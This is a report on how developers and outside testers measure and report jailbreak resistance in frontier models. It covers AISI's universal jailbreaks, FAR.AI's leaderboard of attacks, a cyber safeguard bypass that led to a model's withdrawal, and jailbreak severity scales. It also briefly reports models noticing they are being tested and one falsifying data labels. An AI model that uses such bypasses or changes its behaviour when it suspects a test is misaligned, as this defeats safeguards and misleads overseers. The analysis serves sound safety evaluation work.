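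OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.5 system card that AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity. It worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then made several changes, but AISI could not verify the final setup because the version it received had a configuration fault. OpenAI also said that the launch configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. That result covers only those known jailbreaks, and AISI could not confirm how the released system would handle new ones.

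Anthropic said that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief first round of testing. CNAS, drawing on the system card, adds that AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks with tools within days. Both descriptions may be accurate, but the second sounds much worse. It also makes the bounty result less reassuring. Zero universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours would imply, by the rule of three, that finding one takes at least 330 hours on average. But AISI got a long way towards one in days, presumably because its team had more skill, better tools or more information than the typical bounty hunter.

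The results for GPT-5.6 are the most damaging, and OpenAI published them itself. In every round of testing before launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently with no loss of skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak before release, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

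AISI had a large advantage in those tests. OpenAI gave it the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the model that checks for violations, and instant feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker has none of this and would probably need longer. But nobody has published how much longer, so AISI's times can't be used to estimate how long a criminal group would need. AISI could help by running part of each test with only a customer's access and reporting the two times separately.

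Readers mostly learn about these tests from summaries by the developers, who may have failed the tests they describe. In AISI's list of posts for 2026, up to 26 October, many titles are about evaluations of what a named model can do or how it behaves, including one in September on GPT-6 Astra, but none is about a test of a named model's protections against jailbreaks.

The public evidence on jailbreaks is thinner for models released since September. Anthropic reported that it had not found evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but there could still be many less serious ones. SecureBio's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra was a useful outside check, but it measured refusals on a set of requests, not how long an expert would need to get past the safeguards.

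### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI has tried to solve a different problem, which is that every developer tests its own model in its own way. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on flagship models from four developers in June and July 2026. They combined 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A computer assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

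AI models generated the test's 360 harmful requests, and the researchers selected and reviewed them. There are 72 requests for each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers tested in three rounds. They tried each attack on eight requests per subject, then on 24 new ones if it had worked on at least half, and finally on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that subject.

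| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

The difference between the two pairs is too large for the method to explain. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumptions behind their cost estimates. The leaderboard is therefore strong evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lacked protections that their competitors already had.

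The same numbers show how much a result depends on the attacker. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 46% of the expert's. A tester who tried only 100 random attacks would have had about a 16% chance of seeing none work. The rule of three would then have put the success rate below 3%. That limit would have been correct for more random attacks but far too low for the expert's, which used the same building blocks.

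The zero results also do not rule out many working jailbreaks. The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations. After 1,000 random failures, by the rule of three, up to 0.3% of combinations could still work, which would be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 minimum depends partly on the size of the test. By the researchers' formula, twice as many failed attacks would have roughly doubled it without the model being any stronger.

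The dollar figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would cost. For Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity alone, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24, which seems to be FAR.AI's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The full report estimates $206 for an attacker who screens attacks cheaply before testing them in full, and $954 for one who tests every attack in full. All three figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

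FAR.AI also overstates one result in its announcement, writing that $58 was enough to develop an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every subject. The $58 is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak that works in at least one subject. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, with either random or expert-designed attacks.

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. This might reflect developers' heavy investment in protections against bioweapons, but errors by the automated graders may also have contributed. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of successes throughout the test, an attack that worked on every biology request would have scored about 67%, below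 the 75% needed to count as universal. Reaching that threshold was still possible, since the graders recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3. The graders rarely marked a failed jailbreak as successful, so the high counts for the two weaker models are, if anything, too low.

FAR.AI did not measure whether the harmful answers were accurate. It also used only static attacks, which do not adapt to the model's answers, and tested the models in simple conversations without tools. These choices made the comparison affordable and fair but excluded the persistent attackers developers worry about most.

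Putting these results beside AISI's shows what that leaves out.

| Model | FAR.AI's static attacks | AISI's experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | No universal jailbreak | One for cybersecurity, after six hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No universal jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round reported by launch, often within hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | No universal jailbreak | A jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, extended to longer tasks within days |

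The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the developers had changed their systems between some of the tests and AISI's experts could adapt their attacks. But a reader who saw only the leaderboard might think that no universal jailbreaks were known for these models, even though OpenAI had published AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 four days before the week in which FAR.AI tested Sol.

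In its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, FAR.AI asks developers to use reasonable, up-to-date protections so that readily available jailbreaks can't reliably extract practical help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails lacks defences other developers already use, but that passing does not make a model secure. The standard is therefore useful for ruling out a supplier, but choosing between two models that both pass would take a harder test. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI, and a bank could do the same.

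### Tested versions and released versions

A test result can also be out of date by the day it is published. The configuration fault with GPT-5.5 is the clearest example, but routine improvements to safeguards cause the same problem. OpenAI's four private testing firms worked on GPT-5.6 for more than a month while the company changed the safeguards in response to their findings. Only attacks on the final version test what users will get, and there may be little time left for them before launch.

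FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July. By then, Anthropic had added the classifier with a block rate of over 99% against a single technique. It had not yet retrained the biology classifier, so Fable 5 still sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model, which may largely explain the zero in biology. Because FAR.AI's requests were all harmful, its test could not show whether the safeguards distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones or simply blocked everything. Anthropic loosened the biology protections in August, so the July result was no longer evidence about the version on sale.

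Models with similar names can also have different protections. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three sizes. Sol and Terra launched with the new classifiers that monitor a model's activations, but Luna, the smallest, did not. A customer who chooses Luna because it is cheaper can't assume that the leaderboard's result for Sol applies to it.

The mismatch sometimes makes a product look weaker than it is. OpenAI runs one of its main jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the production classifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on that test, but OpenAI had considerably strengthened the safeguards around the model, so the result didn't reflect most of the change to the product.

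### Models that recognise tests

Testers also have to consider whether a model behaves differently because it has recognised the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looks for signs of recognition in what a model writes. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Forkast reports that Apollo's figure for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort was 41.1%. In AISI's sabotage tests, the figures for Sol were 3.2% and 9%, depending on the set-up.

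These figures can't be read as a simple trend, because the tests and settings may differ. A low figure could mean that the model recognises fewer tests, or that it recognises them without writing that it does. A model can also recognise a test but misunderstand its purpose. In one of Apollo's assessments, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples.

The effect on jailbreak figures is less obvious than the effect on alignment tests. A model that treats an odd prompt as a test might look more robust because it refuses more often than in normal use, or less robust because it complies more often when nobody will use the harmful answer. The percentages above come from alignment tests, so they don't show which of these happens during red-teaming. A classifier that only sorts text into categories gives the same words the same score whether or not the prompt is a test. Figures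 for the whole stack, which includes such classifiers, should therefore be less affected than figures for the model alone.

Testers can reduce the problem by using prompts that look like real traffic. OpenAI does something similar when it takes past conversations and has a new model write the last reply. This works well for ordinary harmful answers, which are common enough to count, but it would help little with universal jailbreaks unless the sampled traffic contained one.

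### The value of raising the cost

Developers have a good reply to much of this, which is that a safeguard can be worth having even if a determined expert can beat it. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so needing a new jailbreak for each exchange would make the work slower and more expensive and the results worse. For biology, it argues much as Anthropic did in its ASL-3 report that a single answer is of little use to someone who needs repeated help.

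OpenAI's monitoring system caught 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples in a deliberately difficult test. If it had an independent 80.6% chance of catching each of ten harmful steps, the chance of missing all ten would be about one in 13 million. But a universal jailbreak removes that independence. Once an attacker has found wording that the monitor misses, the monitor may miss it every time. AISI's experts completed long tasks in this same system, which would be very unlikely if its misses were independent.

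Making jailbreaks harder to find still stops some people. An impulsive teenager is unlikely to spend seven hours on one, and most people could not do what AISI's experts do in that time. Someone who tries for days also gives the developer more chances to notice. The difficulty is less likely to stop a well-funded group. It also matters less if the finder publishes the jailbreak, because everyone else can then use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

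Attackers can also switch models. If Grok 4.5 can provide the same harmful help, the money Anthropic spends protecting Fable 5 mostly changes which model the attacker uses. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. On that estimate, safeguards on a new model might need to hold for only about half a year before attackers can download a similarly capable one. This makes the developers' goal more achievable, but it also means that a slow fix uses up much of the period when the safeguard is most valuable.

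### Reporting that would test the predictions

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, addresses the lack of an agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. AISI has proposed five principles in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a shared benchmark to assess what a jailbreak makes possible, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Any of these efforts could produce a common format, but developers could publish better figures now.

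Developers could start by reporting the time spent by every tester, including those who failed. Suppose 20 experts each get up to 40 hours. Five find a universal jailbreak, after 10, 18, 25, 30 and 38 hours, and the other 15 use all their time without finding one. The developer could report 24 hours, the average for the five who succeeded. But the 20 experts spent 721 hours in total, or about 144 for each jailbreak, and an attacker who could hire the whole group would have had the first one after 10 hours. All three numbers are correct, and readers need the full list to see which one fits the attacker they have in mind. The 50-hour average from Anthropic's 2025 challenge likewise covers only those who succeeded, the four people who answered every question.

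A useful report would also contain:

- The exact version of the model and each classifier, the product or interface, and the dates of the test.
- What the testers could see, with separate results for ordinary access and special access.
- The definition of a universal jailbreak, fixed before testing began.
- Success rates at several levels of effort, such as one attempt, 100 attempts and 40 expert hours.
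- Whether the jailbroken model kept its skills, as in OpenAI's comparison of 83.0% with 83.6%.
- Results from new attacks on the repaired system, as well as confirmation that the old ones no longer work.
- The share of harmless requests that the same version refused.

None of this requires a developer to reveal how an attack works. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish several of these items for some tests, but rarely all of them for the same version.

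Even a complete report would describe only past results, so a developer would have to make a forecast and publish the outcome to show whether its figures predict anything. Anthropic came close in 2025 when it estimated how many days a publicly known universal jailbreak would be available. It could publish the actual number each quarter, along with how long it took to detect and block each jailbreak. OpenAI could do the same for GPT-6 Astra by stating how many hours it expects an expert with ordinary access to need to find one, and then reporting every confirmed case. After a year or two of such records, buyers would know whose pre-launch figures to believe. The records would still miss jailbreaks that attackers kept secret, so they could more easily show that a forecast was too optimistic than that it was right.

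## How serious a given bypass is: the withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Even with a perfect record of how long jailbreaks take to find, people could still disagree about how to respond to the next one. In June 2026, US officials treated a single bypass of Claude Fable 5 as a national security threat, while Anthropic called it minor, and customers lost access to the model for about 18 days. Very few people have seen the evidence on either side.

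### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested the new model, got past its cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday, 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Those companies' findings are not public.

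The White House and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours," according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. But a source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. A Politico account, relayed by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, falls somewhere between these. In that account, Amodei argued over three calls that the bypass was specific and asked for more time and information, but declined to commit to taking the model down.

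At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Lutnick seems to have intended the shutdown. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which Lutnick replied "That's the point" when Amodei told him the model could not remain available under these terms.

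The law firm Mayer Brown calls the order unprecedented. Its *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had long taken the view that using software remotely does not count as exporting it. Lutnick cited the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence among his legal grounds. But *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story about the leaked letter carried by News Times, reports that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

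On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies could then use the model. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if the government trusted those users more than it trusted Fable 5's safeguards.

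### Competing accounts of the bypass

Anthropic argued from the start that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, the company said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. It said the flaws the report described were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

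Anthropic reported on 30 June that several less capable models had found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested at least eight other models on this task, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it.

The government's public case rested mainly on who had reported the problem. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" had found the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) and CNAS. The source's credibility made it more likely that the bypass existed, which Anthropic soon confirmed, but it did not show how much harm the bypass could do. Officials reportedly had better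 evidence in private. According to Politico, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, cited a National Security Agency (NSA) review of Amazon's findings as "proof."

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, says she appears to be the only outside expert who has read Amazon's paper. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems. With the bypass, it repaired the code, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. She considers this ordinary defensive work and thinks no developer could block it without making its model worse at defence.

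Moussouris is well qualified to judge. She co-wrote the international standards for handling software vulnerabilities and sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. But Anthropic chose her as a reader, and nobody else outside the dispute can check her description. Her description also differs slightly from Anthropic's, since she mentions test scripts and Anthropic mentions code that demonstrates an exploit. These may well be the same thing, because one way to test a repair is to attack the flaw and see whether the attack still works. Anthropic's own policy for Fable 5 is to block exploit writing, so by that standard the safeguards did fail, even if the result was harmless.

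More than 100 security professionals also asked the government to lift the controls, in an open letter led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes their view that models of this class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Moussouris, the colleagues who signed had not read Amazon's paper. The letter is good evidence of what defenders need and what other models can do, but it adds little about how serious this bypass was.

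The letter also supports Anthropic less than it seems to, because the signatories' argument implies that no bypass of Fable 5 could have mattered much. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. If that is true, some bypasses could matter a great deal, and the dispute is about whether this was one of them.

| Evidence | Who has seen it | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
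| Amazon's paper | Officials, Anthropic and Moussouris | Summaries by Anthropic and Moussouris |
| Anthropic's tests of weaker models | Anthropic and possibly the partners who helped with its review | The names of the models and the overall result |
| The NSA's review | Officials | A press report that officials called it "proof" |
| Lutnick's letter of 12 June | Anthropic and some reporters | Quotations and the legal grounds |
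| Warnings from at least five other companies | Officials | A press report that the calls took place |
| Government tests of the old and new safeguards | The testers and Anthropic | One sentence from Anthropic |

### What Amazon's test could not show

Mowshowitz thinks there was no jailbreak, but he gives a good argument for the other side. If a bear gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, the problem is that the bear is out. Similarly, a bypass that happened to produce harmless results might have produced dangerous ones for someone with worse intentions.

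Anthropic's comparison with weaker models does not show whether the bypass also unlocked the abilities that set Fable 5 apart, because the flaws in Amazon's test were easy enough for weaker models to find. Anthropic's statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" describes what Amazon's researchers got, and a more ambitious user might have got more.

Mowshowitz proposes an experiment that would settle the matter. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Without knowing where the flaw was, they would try to exploit it using Fable 5 with the bypass, while others tried with the weaker models. If they tested 60 flaws and the bypass never worked, they could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that it would work on fewer than 5% of similar flaws. If it worked on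 20 of the 60 and the weaker models still failed, the government would have been right to worry.

Anthropic and the government could have run such a test between 12 and 30 June, since they had both models and Amazon's paper. Neither appears to have published results from one. The evidence favours Anthropic, because the only independent reader of the paper agrees with the company and no official has publicly described a harmful result. But the evidence is much stronger on what Amazon obtained than on what the bypass made possible.

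### A block rate of "over 99%"

When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it said a new classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report "in over 99% of cases." It said that in the remaining cases the model might give information that was not detailed enough to help an attacker.

The claim covers one technique, and Anthropic did not say how many cases it tried or whether "cases" included reworded versions of that technique. By the rule of three, it would have needed at least about 300 cases to support the figure. The announcement gives no block rate for the old classifier on the same cases, so readers cannot tell how much the new one improved on it. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding, which Moussouris had predicted, according to Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

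A bigger problem is that Anthropic sends blocked requests to another of its models, Opus 4.8, which it had just listed among those that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, a user who repeats Amazon's test may get much the same help from it. The new classifier improves security only if the bypass could have unlocked something beyond Opus 4.8's abilities, and Anthropic says it did not. If Anthropic is right, the fix did very little to protect the public and mostly helped get the model back on sale.

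Even that role is uncertain, because Lutnick did not publicly credit the classifier. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. The German broadcaster DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that he lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Any of these could have influenced his decision more than the 99% figure did.

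### CAISI's reported verdict

Anthropic supported its claim by citing the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong."

Read literally, "they" includes the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had already bypassed. The verdict would then not be evidence that the new classifier improved anything. It would also seem inconsistent with the Commerce Department's decision to restrict the model.

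Others made the endorsement stronger when they repeated it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, attributes the phrase "extraordinarily strong" to CAISI and applies it only to the new safeguards. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* adds a claim Anthropic had not made, that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure.

CAISI seems to have published nothing about Fable 5's safeguards. According to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop making its model evaluations public, so its silence is not a sign that it disagrees with Anthropic. CAISI is also experienced, having completed more than 40 evaluations by NIST's count. But the public cannot see which attacks it tried on Fable 5, how long it spent, or whether "strong" meant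 stronger than other companies' safeguards or strong enough to stop an expert. The UK's AI Security Institute had made quick progress against the original safeguards, so its assessment and CAISI's differ widely.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks," as S&P Global (2026) reports. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. He did not say what CAISI had concluded by 12 June. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A source close to the company told Axios only that the government had not objected. CAISI may have changed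 its mind, or the department may have acted without asking it.

### Anthropic's severity scale

After the model returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon and the other companies in Glasswing, its programme for vetted Mythos users. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

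Whoever rates a jailbreak gives it a score on each of four axes and adds them up to find the level:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for results that match an expert's work or greatly speed it up.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A jailbreak that works on a single flaw scores zero.
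- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models a person needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept secret, gets zero.

Capability gain matters most because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale, with a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rated CJS-4 and a textbook attack that anyone can find in a tutorial rated CJS-0.

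Raters may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it if the formula understates the danger, for example if a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem. This rule stops a company from calculating a high level and then arguing for a lower one, but it does not stop the company from giving low scores to begin with.

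Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, which a huge number of companies used to log activity in their software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model found it today, the severity would be zero, because every scanner already detects it.

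By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would also score zero for capability gain and so be rated CJS-0. If officials thought there was even a small gain, the other axes would count too, including discoverability. By the scale's logic, the bypass had become more discoverable during the dispute, because Anthropic described the technique in general terms on 12 June and Moussouris gave more detail days later, both trying to show that it was harmless.

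### Measuring against tools that already exist

Without comparing a jailbreak with existing tools, a developer might treat instructions from a public tutorial as an emergency.

But the result depends on what counts as an existing tool. If the baseline includes jailbroken rivals, such as the two weaker models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, each developer could point to the weakest safeguards in the industry and rate its own failures as minor. Anthropic avoided this in June by stressing that other models found the flaws without a bypass. The scale should likewise count only what ordinary models provide with their safeguards on, plus what open-weight models can do, since anyone can remove their safeguards.

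Every score also needs a date, because open-weight models catch up within months and a jailbreak that was serious in June could be trivial by December. If a developer is slow to fix a problem, the problem may become less severe without the developer doing anything. The score at the time of discovery is therefore the fairer measure of how well the safeguards worked.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a rival to Anthropic's scale, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10, with up to 4 points depending on how many vendors and models a technique affects. A jailbreak that works on every model therefore scores higher, but it might score low on Anthropic's scale if the information it provides is easy to get elsewhere. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding which technique the industry should fix first, and Anthropic's for deciding whether one company should withdraw a model.

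Resilient Cyber raises other problems, based on experience with CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 scale for software flaws. For years, US federal agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected system does. The government has since moved to a method that includes such factors. The CJS scale similarly gives a jailbreak the same score whether the model is a customer-service chatbot or controls a company's servers, though the second case is more dangerous. The article also warns that developers who own the scale will have trouble persuading others to trust it. Its author would prefer to merge the scale with an existing effort at an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, though he helped found the OWASP project he favours.

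The trust problem already affects individual reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers contest the severity of the jailbreaks FAR.AI finds, set their own timelines for fixes and do not guarantee any fix. A shared scale would give researchers better arguments, but developers would still decide whether and when to act.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the system resembles CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to three of Anthropic's axes, so developers may be converging on a common method, although it comes from the companies whose models it would rate.

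### The CNAS alternative

CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. The proposal also has four axes, most of which overlap with Anthropic's.

| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities | Capability gain | Unlocks, with abilities that are already available at the low end |
| How many requests it works on | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one field or across several |
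| How long a task it works for | No separate axis | Depth: one answer, a conversation or long autonomous work |
| How much effort an attack takes | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition because serious cyberattacks usually take many steps. The UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 sometimes worked for several steps, so it looks more serious than Amazon's on the CNAS axes. The head of the institute's red team announced it on launch day. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports an early belief that the institute's jailbreak had caused the export controls, but later accounts all attribute the controls to Amazon's finding. The government therefore seems to have withdrawn the model in June over the less serious of two known jailbreaks.

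The proposals differ most on who rates a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic's draft leaves this open. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on other companies' models and judge the severity. The government would then choose a proportionate response, such as a simple fix, identity checks or, at the most severe, cutting off public access. If a jailbreak made cyberattacks easier for many people, the government could also help likely targets improve their defences.

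Testing variants would help answer the bear argument, and testing other models would check Anthropic's claim that those models could do the same work. CNAS does not give numerical scores or say how the four axes combine, so two officials could still reach different conclusions from the same tests. If the government kept its tests secret, as it has with Fable 5, outsiders would have to trust the NSA instead of Anthropic.

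### What an agreed process would have changed in June

The warning went from a chief executive to the Treasury Secretary, neither of whom would normally judge a software exploit. With an agreed process, Amazon could have sent its paper to an independent technical team at the same time as it told Anthropic. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had already checked that other models could do the same work, so the team could probably have tested the central claim within a day or two by repeating that comparison.

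The officials and Anthropic would then have had something specific to argue about, such as whether the capability gain was zero or two. They would also have had intermediate options between leaving the model on sale and removing it worldwide. Mowshowitz thinks the evidence was weak, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down while it argued its case. A process could provide for that with a short pause that ends unless the government produces evidence by a fixed date. Even a brief pause would disrupt users. Anthropic said the models had reached hundreds of millions of people, and a member of the British parliament complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

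A severity rating would also have made it harder to justify including Mythos 5 in the withdrawal. Its vetted users already had the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block, so a bypass of those safeguards gave them no new abilities. Withdrawing Mythos 5 mostly interrupted defensive work.

But some of the conflict had little to do with this bypass, and scoring the jailbreak would not have resolved it. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. According to the Post, Anthropic had also damaged trust by adding about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved.

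A severity scale also does not determine how much risk is acceptable. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, a standard no current model meets. Kessler later said the decision rested on the risks of "the dissemination of the model," a broader concern than one jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the government first. If that was the real policy, the severity of Amazon's finding mattered mainly as a reason to act that week.

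The scale is also voluntary. Kessler told Congress that letters like Lutnick's do not need the review by other departments that export licence applications get. A CJS-0 rating would have given Anthropic a better argument on 12 June, but Lutnick could still have signed the same letter.

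## Who can check, and with what access

During the dispute over Fable 5, only officials, Anthropic and one outside expert had read the paper describing the bypass, so everyone else had to decide whom to believe. Readers of most launch claims are in a similar position. Depending on the claim, an outsider might check it using the product on sale, a special account, a version of the model with its classifiers switched off, or the company's internal records and staff.

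### What each kind of access can settle

A customer can refute a claim more easily than confirm it. One working jailbreak disproves a statement that none exist, and one refused bug fix, like the Estonian developer's, shows that the classifiers still block harmless repairs. But thousands of failed attacks only put an upper limit on the success rate. Customers can measure over-refusal well because they use the product for real work with its complete safety stack in place. They usually can't tell which layer blocked a request, though, and the developer may close their accounts if they attack the product systematically.

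A special account removes some of these obstacles. The developer may permit attacks, raise usage limits or let the tester read the model's reasoning. This access suits claims about skilled attackers, but its usefulness depends on the terms. OpenAI gave Apollo Research three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and let it read the model's reasoning on two of those days. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given this test awareness and the short testing time.

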